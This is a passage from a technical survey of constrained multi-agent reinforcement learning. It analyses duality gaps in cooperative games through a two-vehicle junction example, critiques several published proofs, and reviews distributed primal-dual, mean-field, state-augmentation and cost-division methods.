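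The method also extends beyond teams with a shared reward. Alatur and colleagues prove that, for any fixed multiplier $\lambda$, a constrained Markov potential game becomes an unconstrained one in which agent $i$ receives $r_i - \lambda c$. Its potential is the Lagrangian, with $\Phi$ in place of $V^{r}$. Algorithms that find Nash equilibria in unconstrained Markov potential games can therefore carry out the first step.

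The drawback of this simplicity is that the agents learn by violating the constraint. In the table, they collide at twice the permitted rate for three rounds before the multiplier is high enough to stop them. Starting with a high multiplier would avoid those three rounds, but the vehicles would go fast together again once it fell below 5.

### Why one agent has no gap

If the duality gap is zero, maximizing the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers gives the value of the best feasible policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for a single agent, assuming that rewards are bounded and that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition).

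Their proof asks how the best feasible value changes with the budget. Write $P^*(b)$ for the best value under budget $b$. Any price $\lambda$ gives a straight line that never falls below the graph of this function:

$$P^*(b) \le d(\lambda) + \lambda\,(b - \alpha).$$

The line has slope $\lambda$, and its height at the actual budget $\alpha$ is $d(\lambda)$. The dual value is therefore the lowest height at $\alpha$ among all the lines that stay above the graph. If the graph is concave, so that it never lies below a straight line between two of its points, one of those lines touches it at $\alpha$ and the duality gap is zero. The Slater condition ensures that this line has finite slope.

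It remains to show that the graph is concave. Given the best policy for a small budget and the best policy for a large one, concavity requires a policy whose expected reward and cost both lie halfway between theirs, and likewise for every other weighting. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities generally doesn't produce it. For example, if an agent earns 1 for turning left twice in a row, a policy that always turns left and one that always turns right have an average reward of 1/2. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left with probability 1/2 at each turn, and its expected reward is only 1/4.

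Averaging the occupancy measures works because, for a single agent, the set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so that policy's reward and cost are the averages of the original two. In the example, the policy turns left half the time at the first turn and always turns left again after a left turn, because only policy A reaches that second turn. It earns 1/2, as required.

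Most practical policies are neural networks, which cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap stays small if the network can approximate any policy closely. If its action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the desired ones in every state (measured by the total absolute difference), its occupancy measure is within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the desired one. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.1. A flexible enough network can make the gap as small as the designer wants, though not exactly zero.

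### The gap at the junction

A single controller for both vehicles could use this result. Two vehicles that choose independently can't. For each price, the best response is one of the two matched actions, so

$$d(\lambda) = \max\{\,3 + 0.1\lambda,\ \ 4 - 0.1\lambda\,\}.$$

The first term comes from both agents going slow and the second from both going fast. The dual function is lowest where the two terms are equal, at $\lambda = 5$, which gives a dual value of 3.5. (Alatur and colleagues get the same dual value at $\lambda = 1$ because their costs are five times as large.) The best feasible product policy, $x = y = 0.707$, has a return of only 3.09, so the duality gap is about 0.41.

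| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Lagrangian at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both fast | 4 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Each fast with probability 0.707, independently | 3.09 | 0.1 | 3.09 |
| Each fast with probability 0.5, independently | 2.75 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Both fast or both slow, by a shared coin | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

At the optimal Lagrange multiplier, a policy that leaves the whole budget unused has the same Lagrangian value as one that uses twice the budget. Alatur and colleagues conclude that solving the dual problem doesn't guarantee a feasible policy. If the vehicles choose between the two policies with a shared coin flip, they stay within the budget on average and earn a reward of 3.5, but with separate coin flips they earn only 2.75.

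Changing the budget shows where the proof for one agent breaks down:

| Budget | Best product policy earns | Best correlated policy earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With a shared coin, the best reward rises linearly with the budget. Without one, it stays at 3 until the budget reaches about 0.09 and then rises increasingly steeply, reaching 4 at a budget of 0.2. This curve isn't concave, because its value at a budget of 0.1 is 3.09, which is below 3.5, the average of its values at 0 and 0.2. The lowest straight line that stays on or above the curve rises from 3 to 4 over this range. Its slope is 5, which is the Lagrange multiplier the algorithm finds.

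No multiplier makes the policy $x = y = 0.707$ a best response. The policy uses exactly the whole budget, so its Lagrangian is 3.09 for every multiplier, while the best response always reaches at least 3.5. At the multiplier of about 7.9 from the previous section, neither vehicle can gain by changing its own probability. But both would do better by slowing down together, so the policy is a saddle point of the Lagrangian. Proving that an algorithm converges to a point with zero gradient therefore does little to show that it has found a good policy. According to Chen and colleagues in their paper on the duality gap, earlier analyses of primal-dual algorithms for cooperative agents proved only this kind of convergence.

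### What independence does to the occupancy measures

The step that fails is the averaging of occupancy measures. Let $q_{SS}$, $q_{SF}$, $q_{FS}$ and $q_{FF}$ be the probabilities of the four joint actions at the junction, with vehicle 1's action first. If the vehicles choose independently,

$$q_{FF}\, q_{SS} = q_{SF}\, q_{FS}.$$

Both tied policies satisfy this condition because each side is zero. Their average has $q_{SS} = q_{FF} = 1/2$ and no mismatches, so the left side is 1/4 while the right side is still zero. The agents can therefore produce this average with a shared coin, but not with any product policy.

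Chen and colleagues give the general version. For every state $s$, joint action $a$ and agent $m$, a product policy's occupancy measure $q$ must satisfy

$$q(s,a)\, q(s) = q(s, a_m)\, q(s, a_{-m}),$$

where $q(s)$ is how often the policy visits $s$, and the two factors on the right are how often agent $m$ plays $a_m$ there and how often the others play $a_{-m}$. Dividing by $q(s)^2$ gives the usual definition of independence. The flow equations and the budgets are linear in $q$, but these conditions are quadratic, and together they describe a set that isn't convex.

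This difficulty arises only when there are both several agents and a budget. For one agent with a budget, the quadratic conditions disappear and a linear program remains. For a team without a budget, some deterministic policy is optimal, and every deterministic policy is a product policy, so the team can ignore the quadratic conditions. A team with a budget generally has to randomise, and then it needs the quadratic conditions to keep the agents' choices independent. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem and cite an argument that it is probably NP-complete.

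The same observation about deterministic policies gives the gap a simple interpretation. At a fixed price there is no budget, so a cooperative team has a deterministic best response, and letting the agents share a signal wouldn't raise $d(\lambda)$ at all. The dual value is therefore the same for product and correlated policies. For correlated policies, the team is in effect a single agent, and its gap is zero. Hence

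$$\Delta = \text{value of the best feasible correlated policy} - \text{value of the best feasible product policy}.$$

In a cooperative game, the duality gap is the extra reward the agents would gain from a shared signal. In the junction example, the drivers would gain 0.41 per crossing if both could see the same coin flip. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy needs such a signal, and they use this result to construct an example with two safety constraints and a gap of 3/4.

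Agents can sometimes use the time step instead of a coin flip to coordinate. Suppose the same two vehicles meet ten times, with a total budget of one expected collision. They can agree in advance to both go fast on the odd crossings and both go slow on the even ones. This deterministic product policy has an expected cost of exactly 1 and earns 35, ten times the dual value of a single crossing, so the gap is zero. This approach requires a budget that applies to the total and policies that depend on the time step. It is unavailable in the setting Chen and colleagues consider, where policies depend only on the current state.

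### What the primal-dual algorithm still guarantees

Chen and colleagues then ask what the algorithm achieves despite the gap. They consider a policy drawn at random from its $T$ rounds. The expected shortfall of this policy's reward below that of the best product policy goes to zero as $1/\sqrt{T}$. For the constraints, the bound has the form

$$\sum_{k} \lambda_{k,\max} \cdot (\text{violation of constraint } k) \;\le\; \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{T}} + 2\Delta,$$

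where $\lambda_{k,\max}$ is the largest price the algorithm may charge for constraint $k$. They set this cap at

$$\lambda_{k,\max} = \frac{2}{\delta_k}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \Delta\right),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the slack in constraint $k$ under some policy that satisfies all of them strictly. More rounds reduce the first term on the right of the bound but leave $2\Delta$ untouched.

At the junction, the leftover term is small. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the gap is about 0.10. The slack is 0.1 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 1 for a single step, so the cap is about 22. The bound therefore allows a lasting violation of about $0.21/22 \approx 0.009$ collisions per crossing above the budget of 0.1.

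That number can describe only the cost averaged over rounds. The theorem's notation doesn't specify whether the bound applies to the weak or the strong measure of violation. When the vehicles alternate between fast and slow rounds, the weak violation is zero, but the strong violation averages 0.05 per round, more than five times the bound.

The random draw also needs care in practice. Both vehicles must use the same draw, or they are back to independent coins. Even then, if they draw once and keep the result for good, half of all such pairs will always go fast together, with an expected cost of 0.2 on every crossing. Keeping the budget on average over the draw is little comfort to anyone who meets one of those pairs. (Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm without multipliers, which belongs with constrained policy optimisation.)

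### Slater conditions and the size of the price

The slack $\delta_k$ comes from a Slater condition, and multi-agent papers use two versions. The weaker version, which Chen and colleagues assume, requires one joint policy that strictly satisfies every constraint. The other is the strong Slater condition from the previous section, which Ni and colleagues say is often unrealistic. In traffic, it would mean that every vehicle can guarantee that collisions are avoided by changing only its own policy.

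The weaker version limits how high the price can go. Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ leaves slack $\zeta$ in a single constraint. At the best price $\lambda^*$, the dual value is at least $V^{r}(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\zeta$, because $\bar\pi$ is one of the possible responses. The dual value is also at most $d(0)$, the best reward without a budget. Therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{d(0) - V^{r}(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

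Always going slow at the junction earns 3 and leaves slack of 0.1, and the best reward without the budget constraint is 4, so the Lagrange multiplier can't exceed (4 − 3)/0.1 = 10. Its true value is 5. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, derive a bound of this kind so that an algorithm can search a limited range of multipliers. The bound holds even if the duality gap isn't zero. If the slack were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the range would be ten times as wide.

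*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) gives a procedure for checking the strong version. For each agent, the procedure sets up a zero-sum game in which that agent minimises the shared cost and all the others, treated as one opponent, maximise it. If the agent can hold the cost below the budget in this game, it can do so whatever the others do. At the junction, vehicle 1 goes slow and the cost is 0, which leaves slack of 0.1. The condition fails when the third vehicle from the previous section is added. The procedure solves each game only approximately, so a negative result may also mean that the approximation was too rough.

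### A claim that the gap disappears

Feng and colleagues use this condition to claim that strong duality holds for every Markov potential game with a shared constraint. The junction is a counterexample. It is a potential game with one shared constraint, and each vehicle can leave slack of 0.1 by going slowly, so it meets every assumption, but its duality gap is 0.41.

Feng and colleagues describe each joint policy by the probabilities it gives to sequences of states and actions, and write the Lagrangian as a linear function of these probabilities. They then use a minimax theorem to exchange the maximum and the minimum. The theorem requires the set of possible probabilities to be convex and compact, and the error appears to be in the line of the proof that states, without an argument, that it is. For product policies the set isn't convex, because no product policy gives the average of the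 probabilities for "both slow" and "both fast".

The line probably comes from an earlier proof in which it was harmless. Feng and colleagues say that they follow the 2022 paper by Chen, Ma and Zhou, which is about correlated equilibria. If agents share a signal, they can toss a coin between any two policies, and the set is convex. But Feng and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium as a product policy, so their proof covers mixtures that their definition excludes. (The proof also writes the potential in terms of a single value function, which is exact only if the agents share a reward.)

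The strong Slater condition still guarantees a zero duality gap for each agent when the other agents' policies are fixed, because the agent then faces a single-agent problem with slack. This holds for each vehicle in the example, even though their joint problem has a duality gap. If vehicle 2 goes fast with probability 0.8, vehicle 1's best feasible reply is to go fast with probability 0.625, which earns 3.075. The dual value of vehicle 1's own problem, with a multiplier of 8.75, is also 3.075.

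This narrower result is enough for the step of the later convergence proof that uses strong duality, but the proof has a different problem. In each round, Feng and colleagues' algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium at the current price and then adjusts the price. It finally outputs a policy drawn from one of the rounds. They claim that this policy's expected violation, without letting slack in one round offset a violation in another, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, apart from the error in the equilibria. At the junction, however, "both fast" is an equilibrium whenever the price is below 5, and "both slow" is one whenever it is above 5. An algorithm that finds these equilibria ends up alternating between them, and the expected violation stays near 0.05 however long it runs.

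The error seems to occur in the final step. An earlier inequality compares the algorithm's multipliers with any single multiplier held fixed over all rounds. The final step instead uses a comparison multiplier that changes from round to round, depending on whether that round's policy stays within the budget, which the inequality doesn't allow. With a fixed multiplier, safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, as in the bound by Chen and colleagues.

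### Teams that see only part of the state

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, make a similar claim for cooperative agents that each observe only part of the environment (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). They state that the duality gap is zero even though each agent randomises independently. Their theorem requires finitely many actions, a countable set of possible observations and suitably bounded costs. It needs a Slater condition only to guarantee that an optimal Lagrange multiplier exists, not for the gap to be zero.

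The junction is a special case in which each vehicle has two actions and can see the whole state, and nothing happens after the vehicles cross. In the paper, the team minimises a cost, which here is the negative of the reward. By the theorem, the dual value should equal the value of the best product policy, but the dual value is 3.5 and the best product policy's value is 3.09.

Here too, the problem is convexity. The proof considers *mixtures* in which every agent draws a whole policy at random before it starts, independently of the others. The minimax theorem then requires two things of the same operation: averaging two mixtures must produce another mixture in the set, and the Lagrangian must behave well under that averaging. There are two natural ways to average, and each meets only one requirement:

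| How to average "both slow" and "both fast" | Result | Still independent? | Lagrangian at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the joint probabilities | shared coin | no | 3.5 |
| Average each vehicle's probabilities separately | independent coins | yes | 3 |

For a maximisation problem, the Lagrangian of the average must be at least the average of the two Lagrangians, which is 3.5. A shared coin meets this requirement but gives a policy outside the set, while independent coins give a policy inside the set whose Lagrangian is only 3. The paper proves that the set is compact by treating each agent's policy separately, but it justifies the inequality with a fact about averages of joint probabilities. If the agents may share a random draw, both properties hold and the argument works.

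Khan and Subramanian's later work is consistent with this. In the abstract of *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), they write that, according to past results, strong duality in general requires joint randomisation by the team. The paper compares what different kinds of randomisation can achieve, but does not study duality itself.

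An agent can draw a whole policy in advance or randomise at each step. Khan and Subramanian show that the two methods produce the same occupancy measures if all agents randomise independently. Drawing policies in advance therefore can't close the duality gap unless the agents coordinate their draws.

Joint draws can close the duality gap without communication during execution. Khan and Subramanian prove that random draws over deterministic policies achieve everything that random draws over randomised policies do. The team can therefore share one random number before it starts, and each agent then follows a fixed rule based on what it observes. At the junction, the vehicles could agree on a list of coin tosses in the morning and use the next toss at each crossing, without a traffic light or radio contact.

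## Primal-dual algorithms for cooperating agents

Updating the Lagrange multiplier requires knowing the team's expected cost. In a large fleet or a power network, each agent may record only its own cost and exchange messages with a few others, so no agent can add up the total. Distributed algorithms therefore give each agent its own copy of the multiplier, and neighbours compare their copies until they agree.

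### A multiplier without a centre

In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024), each agent has a private reward $r_i$ and a private cost $c_i$. The team maximises the long-run reward per step, averaged across agents, while keeping the long-run cost per step, averaged the same way, below $\alpha$. (The paper minimises an objective cost, so the signs here are reversed.) Every agent sees the whole state and everyone's actions.

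The algorithm is an *actor-critic* method: the actor is the agent's policy, and the critic $Q(s,a;w_i)$ estimates how good each joint action is in each state. Agent $i$ stores its policy parameters, its critic's parameters $w_i$, its copy $\lambda_i$ of the multiplier and running averages of what it has observed. At each step, it does the following:

1. It observes the new state $s'$, its reward and its cost, and computes its penalised reward $\ell_i = r_i - \lambda_i(c_i - \alpha)$. It updates the running averages $\bar\ell_i$ of this quantity and $\hat C_i$ of its cost.
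2. It draws its next action and observes the new joint action $a'$.
3. It computes the critic's error, $\delta_i = \ell_i - \bar\ell_i + Q(s',a';w_i) - Q(s,a;w_i)$, and changes $w_i$ to reduce it.
4. It uses the critic to compare the action it took with its own average action, holding the others' actions fixed. If the action was better than average, the agent makes it more likely.
5. It replaces $w_i$ with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' critic parameters.
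6. It averages the multipliers in the same way and then corrects the result using its own cost:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \Big[\sum_j \xi_{ij}\lambda_j + \eta\,(\hat C_i - \alpha)\Big]_{\Lambda}.$$

Here $\xi_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, $\eta$ is a step size, and the subscript $\Lambda$ means that the agent moves the result back into a fixed range if it falls outside.

The averaging in step 5 lets the agents cooperate. Each critic learns only from its own agent's penalised reward, but averaging spreads this information, so every critic comes to estimate the value for the whole team. An agent can then choose an action that lowers its own penalised reward but raises the others' total by more.

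Suppose each collision at the junction gives vehicle 1 a cost of 2 and vehicle 2 a cost of 0, so the average is still 1. Both vehicles always go fast, both multipliers start at 4, and the step size is still 20. Vehicle 1's expected cost is 0.4, so its multiplier rises to $4 + 20(0.4 - 0.1) = 10$. Vehicle 2's falls to $4 + 20(0 - 0.1) = 2$. The vehicles then average their multipliers, so both get 6, the same value the central algorithm reached from 4. Without this averaging, vehicle 2's multiplier would keep falling to zero, and it would learn to ignore collisions.

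The averaging preserves the team's mean multiplier only if the weights are *doubly stochastic*, meaning the weights each agent gives add up to 1 and so do the weights it receives. The links may change at random, as long as information still spreads through the whole network on average.

Each round of averaging multiplies the agents' expected squared disagreement by a factor below 1, while their private corrections create new disagreement in proportion to $\eta$. Because $\eta$ shrinks over time, the disagreement goes to zero. The critic must also learn faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the multiplier. After 10,000 rounds, Kahe and Kebriaei's step sizes for the critic, policy and multiplier are about 0.004, 0.001 and 0.00025, respectively.

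### What the agents converge to

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the policies converge to a stationary point, where no small change of parameters improves the penalised reward (up to the critic's error), and that the multipliers converge to a common value. If this value is strictly inside the permitted range, the final policy is feasible. If it is at the upper end, the agents may still be over budget and unable to raise the multiplier further.

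A stationary point can be a modest achievement. In the earlier primal-dual run at the junction, the vehicles found the best joint action for every multiplier. An actor-critic learner only asks how the penalised reward changes with its own probability of going fast. For vehicle 1, that slope is

$$(3 - 0.2\lambda)\,y - 1.$$

If both vehicles always go fast, the slope stays positive until $\lambda$ reaches 10, so they keep going fast at twice the permitted collision rate, even though slowing down together becomes better once $\lambda$ passes 5. Once $\lambda$ passes 10, both slow down. The multiplier then falls back to zero, but neither vehicle speeds up again because the slope at $y = 0$ is $-1$ for every $\lambda$. They end up always going slow, which is feasible and earns 3, while the best product policy earns 3.09.

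The example also violates an assumption of the theorem. Kahe and Kebriaei assume that each set of multipliers leads to a single policy, which changes continuously with the multipliers. At the junction, "both fast" and "both slow" are stable for any $\lambda$ below 10.

The feasibility proof needs a repair as well. It treats each agent's multiplier as though only that agent's own cost moved it, which would mean that every agent's own cost must equal the budget once learning stops. In the paper's own experiment, one agent's cost is always zero and the budget is 0.75, so this can't happen. The repair is to follow the mean multiplier instead. The team's average cost drives it, so if it comes to rest strictly inside the range, the average cost equals the budget. (The Slater condition also appears with its inequality reversed.)

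The paper's near-optimality result bounds the difference between the best feasible value and the value of the Lagrangian where the algorithm converges. The bound includes the duality gap and the largest value that the optimal multiplier could take. In the junction example, the second term alone is about 11, while rewards and costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is too loose to be of much use to the designer.

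The experiment is a market with five firms. Each firm picks one of ten output levels, the market price falls as total output rises, and a firm earns the market price minus 1 on each unit. The constraint amounts to a cap of 3.75 on the average market price. During training, the five multipliers converged to a common value and the constraint violation stayed near zero. Kahe and Kebriaei ran no other algorithm for comparison, so the result shows that the method works in this market but not how much profit the firms gave up.

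### Seeing only the neighbourhood

Five firms, each with ten output levels, have 100,000 joint actions, and every critic has to evaluate them. Dai and colleagues drop the requirement that each agent sees everything. In their model, an agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' states, and each agent has its own budget and therefore its own multiplier. The policies are *coupled*, meaning that an agent's action may depend on the states and policy parameters of agents up to $\kappa_p$ links away.

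To improve its policy, an agent has to estimate how its behaviour affects everyone's rewards and costs. Dai and colleagues have it ignore agents more than $\kappa + 2\kappa_p$ links away, where the designer chooses $\kappa$. The reason this can work is that influence travels at most $\kappa_p$ links per step. What an agent does now reaches distant agents only after many steps, and discounting shrinks the effect. The resulting error in the policy gradient is proportional to roughly

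$$\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ reduces the error but requires more communication, while stronger coupling between the policies increases it.

The agents exchange policy parameters and multipliers over a second network, whose links may run one way and change over time. One-way links would bias ordinary averaging towards agents that send to many others. The algorithm therefore uses a *push-sum* protocol. Each agent also passes on a weight, initially 1, and divides its estimate by the weight it has accumulated.

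Dai and colleagues present this arrangement as a way to limit the exposure of sensitive information, since an agent sends its true parameters only to immediate neighbours. The protection seems weak, because every agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's parameters and multiplier, and they prove that these estimates converge to the true values. Storing the estimates also means that each agent needs more memory as the team grows.

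Dai and colleagues' convergence theorem covers less than Kahe and Kebriaei's. It guarantees that at least one of the policies produced during learning is close to stationary, but they state that this policy need not be feasible. They check feasibility in simulation and leave the rate at which constraint violations shrink to future work.

The simulation has 25 transmitters in a five-by-five grid with 16 access points. Each transmitter receives a new packet with probability 0.5 per time slot and earns 1 for every packet it delivers. If two transmitters use the same access point at once, neither succeeds. Each has a discounted transmission budget of 3.56, which lets it transmit in about 36% of slots. The baselines were an earlier primal-dual method with independent policies and MAPPO-Lagrangian, a penalty method that trains with central information. Over 16 training runs, the new algorithm earned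 the highest reward. It initially exceeded the budget, but it was the first to get back within it and finished furthest below it.

Two details of the set-up make this less conclusive. First, with $\kappa = \kappa_p = 1$, an agent receives rewards from everyone within three links, which in this small grid is at least 16 of the 25 agents. The discount factor is 0.9, so the error term shrinks only to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Reducing it to 0.01 would require $\kappa = 43$, but no two transmitters are more than four links apart. Second, the coupled policy that Dai and colleagues tested combines an agent's own parameters, with weight 0.9, and its neighbours' average, with weight 0.1, but the action depends only on the agent's own queue. An independent policy could behave in exactly the same way, so the higher reward must come from how the agents learned.

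### Many similar agents

If the agents are interchangeable, each agent only needs to know what share of the others is taking each action. *Mean-field* methods replace these random shares with their expected values, which leaves one decision problem whose size doesn't depend on the number of agents $N$. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri proved in 2022 that, for cooperative problems with constraints, the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions per agent.

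Suppose $N$ vehicles use a wide junction, each going fast with probability $x$, and the expected cost is 0.2 times the square of the share that go fast. The mean-field version of the cost is $0.2x^2$, so $x = 0.707$ uses exactly the budget of 0.1. But the share varies by chance, and the true expected cost is

$$0.2\left(x^2 + \frac{x(1-x)}{N}\right).$$

With ten vehicles this is 0.104, which is over budget, and with 1,000 it is 0.10004. The error falls faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$ here because the cost is a smooth function of the share. A designer who wants a feasible policy for the real team should therefore tighten the budget by a margin that depends on $N$. The approximation is of little use for a team of two, or for one whose members have different jobs, like the robots around a payload.

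### One policy for every multiplier

Buildings on a shared grid allow a different simplification because their dynamics are *separable*, meaning that what one building does with its battery has no effect on another's battery or demand. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* assumes separable dynamics, and also that each agent acts on its own state alone and that the team's reward and cost are sums of individual ones. Under these assumptions, there is no duality gap. The agents still randomise independently, which causes the gap at the junction, but it has no such effect here because each building's reward and cost are linear in its own occupancy measure and no reward or cost term depends on what two buildings do at the same moment.

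The multiplier may still move back and forth, as it did at the junction. *State augmentation* uses this movement. During training, each agent receives randomly drawn multipliers as an extra input and learns how to behave under each one. Once deployed, it keeps adjusting its multiplier, and its behaviour changes accordingly. The agents then stay within the budget on average over time, even if the policy for any single multiplier would exceed it.

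At each step, an agent raises its multiplier if its consumption exceeds an equal share $c/N$ of the total limit $c$, lowers it otherwise, and then moves it towards its neighbours' average. If the mean multiplier approaches the best central value, the violation is at most

$$L\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\rho^{m}}{1-\rho^{m}}\,\eta\sigma + N\varepsilon.$$

Here $m$ is the number of averaging rounds per step, $\rho$ is lower in better-connected networks, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma$ measures how much the agents' consumption differs. $L$ measures how strongly consumption reacts to the multiplier, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the learned policy. With $\rho = 0.5$, the fraction is 1 for one round, 1/3 for two and 1/7 for three. More communication does not reduce the last term, which comes from imperfect training.

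The main experiment has seven buildings with solar panels and batteries. Two of the buildings have twice the demand of the others. The goal is to minimise the buildings' electricity bills while keeping average grid consumption below 27% of peak demand. Each building also has a private constraint that it must eventually meet all its demand. This constraint has its own multiplier, which the theory doesn't cover.

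When the buildings stopped averaging their multipliers, they still kept to the grid limit, but only by postponing demand indefinitely. The multipliers of the two high-demand buildings rose to the cap of 15. This makes sense because a building with twice the demand exceeds an equal share of the limit even when the district is within it. When the limit was 30% or 40% of peak demand, unmet demand stabilised with averaging but kept growing without it. When the limit was 20%, even the version with averaging failed.

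A second comparison used a central controller that always knew the total consumption:

| Seven buildings, ten runs | Neighbour averaging | Central controller |
|---|---|---|
| Grid consumption (limit 47.14 kWh) | 44.89 | 44.89 |
| Energy cost | $872,978 | $872,229 |
| Final multiplier | 1.49 | 2.11 |

The version without central information had a cost less than 0.1% higher than the version with it. Both left about 5% of the grid capacity unused but kept a positive multiplier on the capacity limit. At an exact optimum, the multiplier on a limit that isn't reached would be zero, so both versions may fall short of the best possible policy.

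The experiment also shows how much the moving multiplier contributes. Of 414 agents trained with fixed pairs of multipliers, only seven stayed within the grid limit without letting unmet demand grow. Four standard multi-agent algorithms then used one of those seven pairs. MAPPO (a multi-agent policy-gradient method) and ISAC stayed near the limit, while MASAC and MADDPG exceeded it. None of the four could adjust its penalties, so this comparison favours the new method.

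The same two trained policies, one for each type of building, controlled systems of up to 1,000 agents. Training took 27 minutes in total, and running time grew in proportion to the number of agents. The published plots for these larger systems show running time and the multiplier, but not consumption or unmet demand.

### Separating reward from cost

The paper contrasts its 1,000 agents with the few dozen it says centrally trained methods can handle. That overlooks DeCOM, which Yang and colleagues had tested with 500 simulated vehicles by 2023. As Kahe and Kebriaei describe it, DeCOM divides each agent's policy into a base policy that pursues reward and a perturbation that adjusts the base policy's choice to satisfy the constraints, so neither part has to learn both tasks.

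DeCOM trains with central information, and its agents must also communicate while acting. This is a restriction for vehicles with unreliable radio contact, but communication can also help. If vehicle 1 at the junction tosses a coin and announces its choice, vehicle 2 can match it, so the message serves as the shared signal that closes the duality gap.

### Dividing a joint cost

None of these methods helps much when a cost applies to the team as a whole. If three robots push a payload into an obstacle, each usually receives the same penalty. The robot that should have steered learns to stop pushing, but so does a robot that was making good progress, and the team can end up stuck.

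*SafeDiSTL* divides the cost according to influence. After each training episode, it computes how much the team's worst safety margin would change if agent $i$'s action at time $t$ changed slightly. The size of this derivative, $z_{i,t}$, determines the agent's share of any cost that arises at time $t$:

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $\Delta c_t$ is the amount by which the violation at that step exceeds the worst one so far. Suppose the overlap between payload and obstacle grows by 2 cm and the three robots' sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1. Their charges are then 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2. Since the average is unchanged, the algorithm can divide the cost when it updates the policies and still use the undivided cost to update the multiplier.

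Computing the derivatives requires a differentiable simulator, which is hard to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact. The shares also don't depend on the direction of a robot's influence. A robot that pushes the payload away from the obstacle can have as much influence as one that pushes towards it, and would then be assigned an equal share of the cost. The paper acknowledges both limits, and adds that the divided costs don't give an unbiased estimate of the original cost's gradient.

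The experiments cover three tasks: three robots push a package past obstacles, four agents travel through narrow passages without losing radio contact, and six districts control how much traffic they send into a city centre. The baselines are MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, and two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. A "safe success" is an episode where the team reaches its goal without any violation. The figures below are averages over six training runs, and the traffic figures are relative to MAPPO.

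| Method | Transport, one obstacle: safe success | Navigation: safe success | Traffic: completed trips | Traffic: time above limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8.8% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 0% | 4.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 32.8% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| Same cost, divided equally | 0.2% | 2.6% | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 43.9% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

SafeDiSTL does best in transport and navigation, though its lead in transport shrinks as the task gets harder. With three obstacles, its safe-success rate is 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

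The row with equal division is the more informative comparison because that version, like SafeDiSTL, trains one policy that all agents share in transport and navigation. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate policy for each agent, so they differ from SafeDiSTL in more than how they divide the cost. The equal-division version almost never succeeds in transport. Other versions with equal division, which changed the cost or the multiplier update, reached at most 5.6% in transport and 12% in navigation. Dividing the cost by influence therefore seems to be what matters in these two tasks.

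In traffic, equal division completed more trips than SafeDiSTL and spent almost as little time above the limit. A likely reason is that every district's traffic adds to the centre's load in much the same way, so working out which district is responsible helps less.

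## Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation tries to prevent violations. In each round, the agents consider only policies close to their current one and use recent data to predict how reward and cost would change. They pick the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget. Primal-dual algorithms instead correct a violation after it has happened, by raising the multiplier until the agents change their behaviour.

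### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed the method for one agent. Their agent has data from its current policy $\pi$ and wants to know the expected cost of a policy $\pi'$ that it has never used. The *cost advantage* $A^c_\pi(s,a)$ is the extra cost the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes back to $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The agent can estimate it from samples, without a model of the dynamics. An exact identity links it to the cost of any other policy:

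$$V^c(\pi') - V^c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A^c_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The states in this average are distributed according to $\mu_{\pi'}$, the occupancy measure of the new policy, which the agent has no data from. Achiam and colleagues replace it with $\mu_\pi$, the occupancy measure of the current policy. This gives a *surrogate*, an approximation that the agent can compute from data it already has. For example, a driver who starts braking later will more often be close to the car in front. The surrogate accounts for the later braking but not for the extra time spent close to that car.

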